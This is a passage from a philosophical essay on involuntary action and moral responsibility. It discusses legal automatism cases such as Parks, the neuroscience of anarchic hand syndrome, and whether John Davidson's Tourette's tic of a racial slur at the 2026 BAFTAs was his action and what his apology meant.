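New Zealand's Supreme Court heard a similar argument about "sexsomnia" (sexual behaviour during sleep). The defendant, Damin Cook, wanted the court to treat his condition as sane automatism, the local term for the non-insane kind. RNZ (2025) reports that the judges unanimously dismissed his appeal. As a result, Cook had to prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, instead of the prosecution having to disprove it.

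In Canada, the consequences of a verdict of not criminally responsible have also changed. A court or review board must now release the person without conditions unless he poses a significant threat to the public. If Parks stood trial today, he would probably not receive a full acquittal, but he might still go home. Under either verdict, the law would treat the stabbing as involuntary. The distinction between the two kinds of automatism is therefore about protecting the public and doesn't help us decide whether a sleepwalker's movements are his own.

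### When someone brings it on himself

Parks did nothing obviously wrong before he fell asleep, but some people who lose control are partly to blame for it, which lawyers call prior fault. The Model Penal Code requires only that a person's conduct include a voluntary act, so a man who knows he has seizures and decides to drive anyway can be guilty because of that decision, even if he was unconscious when his car hit someone.

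In Canada, the dispute has been about drink and drugs. In 1994, the Supreme Court accepted that a man accused of sexual assault could have been so drunk that he was in a state like automatism. There was a public outcry, and within a year Parliament had removed this defence for many violent offences. *The Ontario Court of Appeal Takes a New Look at Automatism* (2022) describes two men convicted under the new law. Thomas Chan ate magic mushrooms, broke into his father's house and stabbed him to death without recognising him. David Sullivan tried to kill himself by taking between 30 and 80 tablets of a drug his doctor had prescribed to help him stop smoking. He came to believe that he had captured an alien, and stabbed his mother when she told him there was no alien.

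The Ontario Court of Appeal found the law unconstitutional because it allowed a court to convict someone without proof that he had attacked anyone voluntarily or could have foreseen any violence. The law also used his intention to become intoxicated in place of an intention to commit violence. The judges thought a reasonable person in Chan's position could not have expected the mushrooms to make him attack his father.

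The Supreme Court of Canada struck the law down in *R. v. Brown* in 2022. Parliament soon replaced it with a provision under which a person can be guilty if he was criminally negligent in becoming so intoxicated. A court has to consider whether he could have foreseen that he might lose control and hurt someone. Under this provision, we blame him for something he did while he was still in control, so we can hold him accountable for the harm without saying that he was in control when it happened. We could have made a similar complaint about Parks if he had attacked someone in his sleep before and done nothing about it.

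Sullivan's case also shows how little we can learn about a person's mind from the word "automatism", since courts can discuss both him and Parks under that heading. Sullivan argued with his mother about whether there was an alien, and he stabbed her because he believed she was one. That belief was a delusion, but it gave him something like a reason. It is unclear whether Parks had any reason, even a dreamed one.

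### Neil Levy's consciousness condition

The philosopher Neil Levy has a more general explanation of why Parks was not responsible. According to the University of Oxford's summary of his book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, Levy claims that we must be conscious of the facts that make an act good or bad for us to have enough control over its moral significance to be responsible for it, and for the act to express who we are as moral agents.

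Levy relies on the global workspace theory of consciousness, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work at the same time without our awareness. One might recognise a face while another tracks where our hands are. Information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of these processes at once, including those for memory, speech and planning. Consciousness here means awareness of information, not what an experience feels like. *Responsibility and Consciousness* (2022) supports this choice by pointing out that people are excused because they didn't know what they were doing, whatever their experience felt like.

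The argument from this theory to responsibility is roughly as follows. What a person stands for depends on many of his beliefs, values and commitments together. An act expresses them only if they had a chance to influence it, for instance by stopping him. They can influence it only if the relevant facts are available to them, and those facts become widely available only by being conscious. Volkov (2016), in *The “Consciousness Thesis” and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy’s Research*, accordingly writes that, for Levy, only the workspace can integrate information at the level of the whole person.

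If Parks had been awake, he would have considered the fact that he was holding a knife over his mother-in-law in light of his affection for her, his memory of her help and his knowledge of what would happen to him. Levy thinks he could not do this while asleep. He suggests that Parks was following action scripts, which are sequences of behaviour learned so well that they can run without conscious supervision. Parks knew the way to the house and had a key to it. A script could have let him follow a bend in the road but left him unresponsive to his mother-in-law's cries.

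This is a good explanation of the drive. Parks must have kept correcting the car's course, which looks like guidance in Frankfurt's sense, but he needed quite limited information to do it. Executive Integration may agree with Levy here, if sleep had put the executive system largely out of action. But the attack is harder to explain this way, because Parks can hardly have practised it. Levy could say that it combined simpler movements Parks already knew, or that something startled him, but this is a guess. The ignored cries don't do much to show that Parks didn't know what he was doing, since people who commit murder while awake ignore them too. The evidence for that comes mostly from the doctors, his history of deep sleep and his lack of a motive.

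If Parks was dreaming, Levy can still excuse him. Suppose he dreamed that he was fighting off burglars. He would then have been conscious of something, but not of the fact that made his act so terrible, which was that he was killing Barbara Woods. We would have to explain his innocence differently, though, because he would be more like a man who shoots at what he takes to be a wolf than like a patient whose leg jerks.

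The best objection to Levy is that an act can express what someone cares about even if he is unaware of its moral significance. Philosophers such as Nomi Arpaly and Angela Smith defend views of this kind. A man who always forgets his sister's birthday, and has never noticed that he remembers everyone else's, may be showing how little he cares about her. Levy could reply that the forgetting reflects only one of the man's attitudes, not his whole outlook. But he would then be assuming that we can blame people only for what reflects their whole outlook, which his opponents don't accept.

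We can't use Parks's case to decide between these views, because he was fond of his mother-in-law and the attack didn't seem to express anything he felt about her. To do that, we would need a sleepwalker who had hated his victim for years. Levy would excuse this sleepwalker too, because he never had the chance to weigh his hatred against everything else he cared about. Levy's opponents could say that the killing showed the man's hatred, but they would have to show that the hatred had guided him, rather than that he had just followed a familiar route to the house of someone he happened to hate.

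Levy's condition also leaves open whether Parks did anything at all that night, because it concerns when an act expresses a moral agent, and a person might perform an act that doesn't. In *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci regard Parks as a case of marginal agency, in which someone is open to some of the responses we make to responsible people but not to others. If they are right, we could say that Parks drove the car without holding him responsible for murder. It might also make sense for him to apologise to his father-in-law, even though punishing him would be unfair.

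## A hand that acts against the person's will

Kenneth Parks was apparently asleep when he attacked his parents-in-law, so he couldn't object to what his hands were doing. People with anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are awake and see one of their hands grasp things or interfere with the other, but they can't stop it just by deciding to.

*The Agent as Her Self* (Rigato, 2016) quotes a patient who would light a cigarette and balance it on an ashtray, and then her left hand would reach over and stub it out. The hand also took things out of her handbag without her noticing, and she lost many of them before she realised what was happening.

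### Patients who hold their own hands down

In *The Role of White Matter Disconnection*, Pacella, Ricciardi and colleagues (2021) followed a 71-year-old woman, BG, for six months after a stroke. Her left hand floated up and grasped at nearby objects. It interfered with her right hand when she was dressing, washing or doing housework, and it sometimes disturbed people nearby. Within three months, objects attracted the hand less strongly, but after six months the grasping and the conflict between her hands still came and went, and she was still restraining the left hand. She did not say at any of the four assessments that it felt alien to her.

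*Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 37-year-old man whose left hand undid what his right hand had just done. If he put down a plate or some money with his right hand, his left hand took it back. He and his family called it a "thief hand", and he dealt with it by wrestling with it or sitting on it.

Doctors often call all such cases "alien hand", but they use the term in different ways. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) reserves it for a weak or paralysed limb that the patient disowns, sometimes insisting that it belongs to someone else. Other researchers also use it for a limb that moves. It is clearer to call a hand anarchic if the patient recognises it as his own, and alien if it feels foreign to him. A patient with an anarchic hand loses the sense of agency over it but keeps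 the sense of ownership.

Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020), in *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, found both kinds among 30 patients with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative brain condition that often affects one side of the body more than the other. They asked the patients 13 questions, such as whether the hand ever floated up on its own, and had a relative or carer check the answers. Fifteen patients felt the limb was not theirs, and all fifteen also had unwanted movements. Another six had unwanted movements but still felt the limb was their own. Only five patients felt someone else was controlling the hand.

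Unwanted movements alone therefore don't seem to make a hand feel foreign. The researchers suggest that patients may first lose control of the limb and later stop feeling that it is theirs, but they would have to follow patients over time to find out. They also found that patients who had more trouble copying gestures or miming actions on request did not report more of these symptoms. This makes it less likely that the unwanted movements are just a by-product of difficulty making deliberate ones.

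In utilisation behaviour, objects also set off actions, but the patient doesn't resist them. A man may pick up a pair of glasses in front of him and put them on, then put a second pair on over the first. Moore and Fletcher also describe a patient who was told that he was in an art gallery and began to browse and comment on the pictures on the walls. When asked why they are doing these things, such patients give a superficial reason.

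### Why the hand moves

On one influential theory, two systems at the front of the brain prepare our movements. The medial system, near the midline, includes the supplementary motor area and starts actions that come from our own aims. The lateral system, nearer the sides, prepares responses to our surroundings. Wolpe, Hezemans and Rowe (2020), in *Alien limb syndrome*, give the example of an apple on a table. Seeing it is enough for the lateral system to prepare a grasp, but whether we take the apple normally depends on whether we are hungry and whose apple it is. If damage to the medial system removes this restraint, the hand takes the apple anyway.

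The division is probably too simple, since the supplementary motor area also helps produce sequences of movements prompted by things around us. Another theory is that the apple prompts several possible actions at once, such as touching, grasping or pushing it, and that these compete until other parts of the brain favour one. An anarchic hand would then result when damage prevents the frontal regions from influencing the competition. Neither theory easily explains why the condition also occurs in some patients whose damage is only towards the back of the brain.

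When the two hands work against each other, a more plausible explanation is damage to the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. The half that directs a task normally restrains the other through this bundle. If the bundle is damaged, the other half may start its own movement with the hand it controls. The man with the "thief hand" had this damage.

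BG's case suggests that these explanations may be compatible. Her stroke had damaged the back of her right hemisphere but not her frontal cortex, yet her hand grasped at objects as if the damage were frontal. Pacella and colleagues used a scan that traces nerve fibres and found that she had lost connections between the back and the front of the brain, as well as part of the corpus callosum. Her frontal regions may have been healthy but unable to function normally.

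This is a reasonable explanation, but one patient can't establish it. BG also had problems with attention and planning, which may have contributed to her symptoms. The researchers had no scans of healthy people made in the same way, so they compared the two halves of her own brain. Most people who have a stroke never develop an anarchic hand, so we would need to know why patients with similar damage don't have one.

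Collecting published cases is of limited help. Moghib and colleagues gathered 72 cases from 62 reports, with patients aged 9 to 89, and sorted them by whether the condition was frontal, callosal or posterior. But their table seems to list five patients twice. One 77-year-old woman appears once as a posterior case and once as a frontal one, which suggests that the total is too high and that the categories are hard to apply. Doctors are also more likely to publish a striking case than an ordinary one.

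A better way to use many cases is to check whether lesions in different places that cause the same symptom all fall within one network. Darby and colleagues did this for alien limb and for akinetic mutism, in which a patient is awake but hardly moves or speaks. According to Wolpe and colleagues, the network for alien limb is centred on the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. *The collapse of the wave function as the mediator of free will*, a speculative paper about quantum physics, links akinetic mutism to a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex. If this is right, the desire to act and the sense of being the one who acts depend on different networks, but it doesn't follow that the will is located in either. The same paper mentions patients who developed akinetic mutism after surgeons removed the supplementary motor area, and who had largely recovered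 within three months.

### Scanning an unwanted movement

For *Alien Hand Syndrome* (2010), Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky scanned the brain of WH, a 75-year-old man who probably had the same kind of disease as Lewis-Smith's patients. His left hand had started grabbing his face. If he tried to pull it away with his right hand, the left hand gripped harder and scratched him, so at night he covered his left arm and kept the bedside lamp on.

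Because the researchers could not wait for WH's hand to attack him in the scanner, an experimenter gave each hand a slight push every two seconds, in blocks of 16 seconds. His left hand pushed back each time, though he didn't mean it to, and his right hand did nothing. In a second experiment, he deliberately bent and straightened each hand. When his left hand moved, the motor cortex and the precuneus were active whether or not he intended the movement. The right inferior frontal gyrus, which helps people hold back responses, was active only when the movement was unwanted.

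The researchers suggest that WH was trying to stop his hand. If so, activity in this region reflected his resistance rather than causing the movement. But they compared the unwanted movements with pushes to the healthy hand, and the deliberate movements with rest. To show that the region responded differently to unwanted and deliberate movements, they would need to compare the two directly, and they reported no such comparison. Pushing back against a nudge is also much simpler than grabbing one's own face. It may have more in common with the long-latency reflex, which resists a push on anyone's arm.

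*A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* describes the few other scans that exist as contradictory. One reason is that the researchers studied quite different movements. In one patient whose fingers writhed, for instance, only the primary motor cortex was active.

### Prediction and the feeling of control

These findings mostly concern why the hand moves. We also need to explain why the movement doesn't feel like the patient's own, and the best-known explanation is the comparator model. Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. On this model:

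1. Her motor system compares where her hand is with where she wants it to be.
2. It works out a command to the muscles that would close the gap.
3. It sends the command and keeps a copy, which scientists call an efference copy.
4. It uses the copy to predict what she will feel and see as her arm moves.
5. It compares the prediction with what she actually feels and sees. A small difference allows her to correct the movement. If the two match, she has the sense that she moved her arm, but if they are very different, it seems to her that something else moved it.

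An anarchic hand doesn't fit this model easily. The command to grasp comes from the patient's own brain, and the hand usually carries it out quite well. If her motor system copied the command normally, the prediction would match what she felt, and she should experience the grasp as her own. Supporters of the model therefore have to suppose some other fault, perhaps that her brain produces no copy or cannot compare the prediction with the feedback from her hand.

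Evidence also suggests that people can feel they have moved without any comparison. Moore and Fletcher describe an experiment in which Desmurget and colleagues stimulated patients' brains during surgery. When they stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients felt an intention to move. With a stronger current, patients believed they had moved, though the researchers detected no movement. When the researchers stimulated part of the premotor cortex, patients moved without feeling that they had.

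Moore and Fletcher think the brain instead estimates whether we are the agent from several cues. These include internal cues, such as the intention to move and the predicted result, and external ones, such as seeing the hand move or hearing someone say who moved it. The brain gives more weight to the more reliable cues. In the simplest version, a cue's reliability is 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the estimates it gives, and its weight is its share of the total reliability. Our existing beliefs also affect the estimate. People at a séance who expect a spirit to move the table may fail to notice that they are pushing it themselves.

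This account would explain the difference between an anarchic hand and utilisation behaviour. A woman with an anarchic hand still knows what she is trying to do, so when she sees her hand doing something else, she doesn't take this as evidence that she is the agent. A man with utilisation behaviour can't consult his own aims. He sees himself putting on a second pair of glasses, notices no conflict and assumes that he meant to do it. Moore and Fletcher admit that much of this account is speculative and that most of the evidence for it is indirect.

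### When a tone pulls on a button press

Many psychologists use an effect called intentional binding to try to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. When someone presses a button and a tone soon follows, she perceives the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier. Since the effect doesn't occur when something else moves her finger, they have often taken stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

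Wolpe, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *The medial frontal-prefrontal network for altered awareness and control of action*, tested ten patients with corticobasal syndrome and sixteen healthy people. Participants watched a clock hand go round, pressed a button when they liked and said where the clock hand had been when they pressed it. In some trials, a tone followed the press after 250 milliseconds. The tone made the press seem 23 milliseconds later on average to healthy people. To the patients, it made the press seem 40 milliseconds later with the less affected hand and 153 milliseconds later with the more affected hand.

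The patients with the strongest binding also reported the most alien-limb symptoms in their worse hand (the correlation was 0.79), even though, on the usual interpretation, the patients had an unusually strong sense of agency over that hand. The researchers' explanation is that people estimate the time of the press from two cues, their own signals about the movement and the tone. If the movement signals are four times as reliable as the tone, they get a weight of 0.8 and the tone gets 0.2, so the press seems to shift by a fifth of the 250 milliseconds between the press and the tone, or 50 milliseconds. If the movement signals become so noisy that they are no more reliable than the tone, each cue gets half the weight and the shift grows to 125 milliseconds.

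The study provides some support for this, since patients whose estimates varied more without a tone also tended to show stronger binding. If the explanation is correct, binding reflects how much someone relies on the tone, and she may rely on it because her sense of her own movement is poor. We therefore can't infer the strength of her sense of agency directly from binding. The patients also pressed the button on purpose, so the study doesn't cover the affected hand's unwanted movements.

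### Whose grasp is it?

The hand that stubbed out the cigarette had to find it, take hold of it and press it down in the right place. When WH tried to pull his left hand from his face, its grip tightened. Such movements seem purposive in Frankfurt's sense because they adjust to interference. They are much more flexible than a knee jerk, but the patients neither intend nor accept them.

The best case for calling the hand's movements the patient's actions comes from Hyman's idea that a person acts when her cognitive and motor systems cooperate for the good of the whole. Putting out a cigarette relies on the patient's eyesight, her familiarity with ashtrays and a movement she has probably made thousands of times. The ability to reach for nearby things is generally useful to people, even if it does this patient no good. Hyman also counts verbal tics as things a person does, so he can't exclude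 the hand's movement merely because the patient didn't intend it.

But if the patient's sister asked her why she had put out her cigarette, she could honestly answer that she hadn't, and that her hand had done it. Few people would think she was making an excuse. Hyman could reply that her systems are not working together, because those that track what she is trying to do have no part in the movement. He would then be close to Bianchi's principle of Executive Integration. The patient's executive system seems to work against the hand, since she remembers that she wanted to smoke and tries to stop the movement.

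Someone who accepts Bianchi's view can still say that a part of the patient acted, in the broad sense in which a heart acts when it pumps. Patients often talk as if the hand were an agent in a much richer sense. One called his left hand "evil", though he knew it was his. We shouldn't take this literally, because a hand has no wishes, and the "thief hand" didn't want the money. It is also hard to say which part of the patient is acting. WH's motor cortex was active both when his hand pushed back and when he moved it deliberately. Whether a movement is deliberate may therefore depend on how the parts are connected at the time rather than on which part is active.

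BG's test results also pose a difficulty for Bianchi. BG's executive functions were still poor six months after her stroke, but when she washed or dressed with her right hand, she was surely doing it herself. Bianchi could say that BG's executive system worked well enough for that, but this again raises the question of how much that system must contribute.

Rigato holds that the hand's movements are not actions. She classes them as behaviour, which also includes blinking, and thinks that behaviour is action only if the agent is its author. To be its author, the agent must form an intention for certain reasons and then produce the movement in accordance with it. The patient did neither. Rigato also argues that an agent must be more than the sum of her mental states, with a power of her own to cause things. The anarchic hand gives us no reason to accept this further claim. A philosopher who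 explains actions by their mental causes can also deny that the patient put out her cigarette, because she had no intention of doing so.

Rigato and a follower of Bianchi could agree that the patient didn't put out her own cigarette. They would disagree about whether anything in her acted, but the answer depends largely on how broadly we use the word "action".

Utilisation behaviour is harder to classify, because the man with two pairs of glasses on doesn't object to what he is doing. But if he accepts it only because he can't consult his own aims, his acceptance isn't good evidence that those aims influenced what he did. His feeling that he is the one acting may be poor evidence for a similar reason.

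Something in a person can therefore steer a movement towards a goal without the person making the movement. For the movement to be hers, the steering also has to depend on what she is trying to do. Patients can sometimes stop the hand, and Moghib and colleagues list a 72-year-old woman who did so by telling it not to move. But a man can also stop his arm when it floats up after he has pressed it against a wall, and that doesn't show that he is raising it.

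Patients may still be responsible for what the hand does, much as a driver who knows he has seizures may be responsible for a crash. Once BG knew how her left hand behaved, a neighbour might reasonably have expected her to keep it away from his coffee.

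## Involuntary speech: the tics at the 2026 BAFTA awards

Tourette syndrome is a neurological condition that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics. For some people, these include words they would never choose to say. People ask what the speaker meant by such a word, though they wouldn't ask what a patient meant when an anarchic hand stubbed out a cigarette. Both are involuntary movements, but someone who says a word usually means something by it.

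### The ceremony and the broadcast

On 22 February 2026, John Davidson, a campaigner who has Tourette's, attended the British Academy Film Awards in London, where *I Swear*, a film about his life, had six nominations. He shouted a racial slur while two Black actors, Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo, were presenting an award. BAFTA had told the audience beforehand that he was in the room and that they might hear strong language.

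Davidson was sitting about 40 rows from the stage. In an interview quoted in Bleeding Cool's *BAFTA Awards* (2026), he said he didn't think anyone on stage could hear him until Jordan and Lindo seemed to look up. Soon afterwards, he left and watched the rest on a screen. By his own count, he shouted perhaps ten different offensive words that night. He shouted the slur again about ten minutes after the first time, during the award that went to Wunmi Mosaku, Jordan and Lindo's co-star in *Sinners*.

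The BBC began its broadcast two hours after the event. Its editors had cut the second slur but left in the first, and the recording stayed online overnight. Michigan Public's *BAFTAs apologize after guest with Tourette syndrome uses racial slur during ceremony* (2026) quotes the apology, in which the BBC called the tics involuntary and said it regretted that nobody had edited the slur out.

In his first statement, Davidson said he was "deeply mortified" if anyone thought his tics were intentional or carried any meaning (The New Daily, 2026). Some people did think so, including the actor Jamie Foxx. TMZ's *Tourette's Activist John Davidson to Watch BAFTA Separately After N-Word Outburst* (2026) links to a video in which Foxx claims that Davidson meant it.

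The people who had been in the hall mostly criticised the institutions. Lindo wished that someone from BAFTA had spoken to him and Jordan afterwards. Hannah Beachler, the production designer of *Sinners*, wrote that Davidson had also directed the slur at her on the way to dinner, and called the situation "almost impossible". TheWrap's *'Sinners': Delroy Lindo, Hannah Beachler Speak Out After BAFTAs Tourette N-Word Incident* (2026) reports that she thought an apology at the end of the show, addressed to people "if" they were offended, had made it worse. Mosaku told an interviewer that she had no hard feelings towards Davidson but wasn't sure she could forgive the BBC for the broadcast (Allen, 2026, *'I can't understand it'*).

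### An itch or a sneeze

Before a tic, many people with Tourette's feel a growing unpleasant sensation that doctors call a premonitory urge. In *The BAFTA Tourette racial slur controversy, explained*, Zito (2026), a sociologist who has Tourette's, compares it to an itch that needs scratching. She adds that other people's tics come on suddenly, like an unexpected sneeze. Some people can hold their tics back for a while, though this often causes greater discomfort later, while others can't hold them back at all.

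The two comparisons suggest different views of what a tic is. A sneeze happens to a man even if he feels it coming and delays it. But scratching an itch is something he does, although he didn't choose to have the itch. Clinicians have long debated whether tics are involuntary movements that sometimes come with a warning, or movements that people make, more or less willingly, to relieve an involuntary urge.

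Many patients seem to take the second view. In a 1993 survey of 135 people with tic disorders, aged 8 to 71, James Leckman and colleagues found that 93 per cent reported premonitory urges and 92 per cent described their tics as wholly or partly a voluntary response to them. The 92 per cent includes people with very different experiences, though. A woman who could have waited until she left the room and a woman who gave in after two painful seconds might both call their tics partly voluntary.

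The timing of urges also fits this view up to a point. In 2016, Valerie Brandt and colleagues asked adults with Tourette's to rate their urges continuously while the researchers recorded their tics. The urges tended to grow before a tic and fade after it. We would expect this if people tic for relief, but we would expect much the same if the urge were an early sign of a movement that was coming anyway, like the tickle that comes before a sneeze and disappears after it.

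Measurements of brain activity gave some support to the first view. When people move in their own time, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential usually appears over the brain beforehand. In 1981, José Obeso and colleagues found no normal readiness potential before patients' simple tics, but did find one when the same patients imitated their tics on purpose. Later researchers found one before some patients' tics. A missing readiness potential doesn't prove that a movement is involuntary, though. A woman who catches a falling cup may show little or no readiness potential because she is reacting to something, and a person who tics in response to an urge may be reacting too.

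Tourette's may also affect people's experience of movements they do intend. In 2011, Giovanna Moretto and colleagues asked people to press a key whenever they liked and to report when they first felt the intention to press it. Adults with Tourette's reported the intention later than healthy people did. Perhaps someone who has urges all day finds it harder to notice a faint intention among them. That would be a reason to be careful with patients' reports about which movements are voluntary, including those in Leckman's survey, though the experiment tested key presses rather than tics.

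The effects of suppressing tics are also uncertain. Licari (2026) writes in *How Tourette's causes involuntary outbursts* that trying to hold tics in can make them worse. But in a small experiment by Michael Himle and Douglas Woods (2005), children who had been suppressing their tics did not tic more afterwards than they had before. If that is typical, the main drawback of suppression may be the discomfort and effort of holding back, rather than a burst of tics later. That discomfort and effort are still considerable for someone who is also trying to follow a lesson or a film.

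BAFTA (2026) therefore overstated the case when it said that people have "no control" over verbal tics. Some people have limited control over when they tic, but this doesn't mean they can avoid ticcing altogether or choose what comes out, and stress makes tics more frequent. According to The A.V. Club's *After an involuntary outburst at BAFTA*, Davidson told an interviewer that he began the evening with noises and movements, and that his tics increased as he became more nervous. The live event lasted three hours, and even someone good at suppressing tics could hardly have relied on doing so for that long.

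Someone who craves a drug may also resist the urge for a while, but they want the drug. Someone with an urge to shout a slur may want nothing from shouting it except for the urge to stop.

### Why that word?

Doctors call obscene or offensive tics coprolalia. The Tourette Association of America's *TAA Statement on the 2026 BAFTA Awards* (2026) says that about 10 per cent of people with tic disorders have it, and Licari gives 15 to 20 per cent for people with Tourette's. According to the Association, coprolalia occurs in response to the social setting, and people often report saying "the worst thing at the worst time".

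Davidson's tics that evening were clearly related to what he saw and heard. When BAFTA's chair began to speak, he shouted "Boring". When the host, Alan Cumming, joked about his own sexuality and about taking Paddington Bear home, Davidson had homophobic tics and shouted "paedophile". He thought he probably shouted that word because Paddington is a children's character. He shouted the slur at Black people. Random twitches of the speech muscles would be very unlikely to fit the occasion so often.

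Some process in Davidson's brain must therefore have registered who was there and connected them with a particular word, using some information about what the word means, or at least about whom it insults. In this respect, the tic is more like an anarchic hand finding a cigarette than a knee jerk. It is easy to see why some listeners concluded that he had revealed what he really thought.

But someone can know what a word means, whom it insults and how much it would hurt them without believing anything insulting about them. Jordan and Lindo knew this too. That knowledge is enough to explain why the word fitted the occasion, so we don't need to suppose that Davidson also held a racist belief.

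Zito explains why tics might produce offensive words in particular. Because taboo words are emotionally charged, the brain's language and emotional networks tend to encode them more strongly than neutral words. Tics arise from faults in circuits that help to control movement and impulses, so a strongly encoded word might be harder to hold back. Trying to avoid a word may also bring it to mind. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner, people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. This may not hold for coprolalia, but if it does, it would help to explain why people say the very words they most want to avoid.

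A reasonable test of whether tics express beliefs would be to compare many people with coprolalia who feel differently about the group a slur refers to. Suppose two men with coprolalia grew up hearing the same slur, and one despises the people it refers to while the other has married into a family of them. If coprolalia expressed beliefs, we would expect the first man to shout the slur more often, and to shout it less if he lost his prejudice. If it depended on what would be most terrible to say, the second man might shout it more often, particularly around his wife's parents. The researchers would have to allow for how often each person had used the word deliberately, because a prejudiced man might shout it more often simply from practice.

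The words a person shouts as a tic can be false. Zito gives the example of someone who shouts "I have a gun!" when the police stop him. An unarmed man who shouts this doesn't believe it and has strong reason not to say it. His tic fits the situation because it is dangerous to say. "Boring" is less clear, since Davidson may well have been bored. Even if he was, it wouldn't follow that this was why he shouted it.

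The slur is very little evidence that Davidson is prejudiced, because someone with coprolalia might shout it in front of Black actors whether or not he was prejudiced. How Davidson treats people and what he says when he isn't ticcing would be better evidence.

Davidson also overstated his case a little. It would be more accurate to say that his tics can depend on his knowledge and fears without expressing his opinions. He said that what he shouts is "the opposite" of what he believes, but if this were always true, his shout of "Boring" would mean that he found the speech interesting. He also said that his tics have nothing to do with what he thinks or feels. Yet he described his condition as searching out whatever would most upset him and the people around him, and what upsets him depends on what he thinks and feels.

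### Did Davidson do it?

Endorsement gives the clearest result. Davidson said he would never use the word and would completely condemn it if he didn't have Tourette's. He had already spent decades explaining to the public that he doesn't mean his tics, so there is less reason to doubt him than someone who disowned a remark only after it got him into trouble.

He knew he would tic at the ceremony, but he didn't know that people on stage could hear him. People who feel an urge before a tic may not have time to do anything about it, and being able to delay a shout is different from choosing its words.

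The test of responsiveness to reasons gives a stranger result. The presence of two Black actors on stage was a strong reason not to shout the slur, yet it seems to have set off the tic. The process that produced the word was therefore sensitive to a reason against saying it, but in a way that made Davidson more likely to say it. When he saw that his tics could be heard on stage, he responded to reasons in the ordinary way and left the hall, which was plainly his own action.

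John Hyman nevertheless counts some verbal tics as things a person does. Shouting a word that fits the occasion uses both the cognitive and motor systems, as his principle of Integration requires. It is less clear which of Davidson's ends the shout served, since it ruined an evening that should have been a celebration for him. If Hyman answers that cooperation between the two systems is generally useful, he again has trouble excluding the movements of an anarchic hand from the things a person does.

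If Hyman is right, Davidson did shout the slur, and wasn't merely the place where the shout occurred. It doesn't follow that he intended to shout it, that it shows what he stands for, or that anyone may blame him. In Gary Watson's terms, the shout could be something he did without being attributable to him, and holding him accountable for it would require still more. Philosophers who blame people for whatever reflects their judgments also have no reason to blame Davidson, unless they can show that the shout reflected one of his judgments.

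We can think it reasonable for Davidson to have gone to the ceremony, even though he knew he would tic and some of the harm fell on other people. Someone might blame him as we can blame a driver who knows he has seizures, but the driver puts lives at risk, often without telling anyone, and could take a bus instead. BAFTA knew about Davidson's tics, and he understood that the broadcast would leave out any swearing. To avoid this kind of blame, a person with severe coprolalia would have to stay away from almost every public place, and Zito reports that many do withdraw from public life.

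### Apologising without being at fault

Davidson tried to contact Jordan, Lindo and Beachler to apologise directly, according to Dawn's *Tourette's activist John Davidson explains involuntary outburst at BAFTAs, apologises to presenters* (2026). If he wasn't to blame, he may seem to have had nothing to apologise for.

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar problem in "Moral Luck". He imagines a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Everyone who hears of it will be sorry, but the driver will feel something that a passer-by can't, because he hit the child. Williams called this agent-regret. The driver's friends would rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and carried on with his work. He may want to do something for the family, though he knows he can't make up for their loss.

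Davidson's position seems much like the lorry driver's, except that the driver was doing something intentionally, driving, when he unintentionally caused the child's death. Williams allowed agent-regret to extend to almost anything a person causes through something he did intentionally. Davidson didn't shout intentionally, so if we follow Williams closely, his regret has to attach to something else he did, such as going to the ceremony or staying in his seat. This is possible, but he is probably upset about the shout itself, because his own voice insulted two people.

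David Enoch's account fits the shout better. In "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), he distinguishes between being responsible for something and taking responsibility for it. He uses the term "penumbra" for the area between what is fully our own doing and what has nothing to do with us. We aren't already responsible for what falls within this area, but we can make ourselves responsible by taking responsibility, much as we can give ourselves a duty by making a promise. Sometimes we ought to do this, and we can be criticised if we refuse. On this view, the lorry driver who shrugs and drives on was not at fault for the accident, but he is at fault for refusing to have anything more to do with it.

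A tic seems to belong in the penumbra. Davidson's shout was far less his own than a considered remark would have been, but it had more to do with him than a stranger's shout would have. If Jordan had asked for an explanation, we would expect Davidson to give it, and it would be odd for a stranger to apologise in his place.

But Enoch's account might be too demanding. A man who accidentally hits a child may do so once in his life, whereas someone with severe Tourette's may say offensive things dozens of times a day. If he had to take responsibility each time, he would spend much of his day apologising. One answer is that he needs to take responsibility only when a tic has seriously hurt someone. Another is that an apology for a tic needn't involve responsibility at all. Davidson could be telling Jordan and Lindo that he knew the word had hurt them and that he rejected it.

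On any of these views, an apology can admit harm without admitting fault. This also helps explain Beachler's complaint about the apology to people "if" they were offended. The host could truthfully say nobody had meant harm, but had no reason to leave open whether anyone had been hurt.

Taking responsibility can also mean preparing for the next time. *I Swear* has seven nominations for the BAFTA Scotland awards on 15 November 2026. TMZ reports that Davidson will watch the ceremony with his family and friends by video link from a separate room at the venue, an arrangement he suggested himself. It would be different if BAFTA had forced this on him. After the February ceremony, some people proposed putting him in a soundproof box, and a columnist quoted in The Week's *The Tourette row at the Baftas* objected that people who knew about segregation should know better.

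### The broadcaster's mistake

Mosaku was particularly upset that the BBC had, as she saw it, chosen to keep the slur in. The BBC's complaints unit ruled in April that nobody had made that choice. According to Paul, in *BBC broke editorial standards by airing BAFTAs racial slur, review finds*, the unit found that the broadcast had breached the BBC's standards, but that the first slur was so indistinct that the production team might well not have recognised it. The team had cut the second slur at once, and the unit saw no reason why they would apply the rules to that one and deliberately ignore them for the first.

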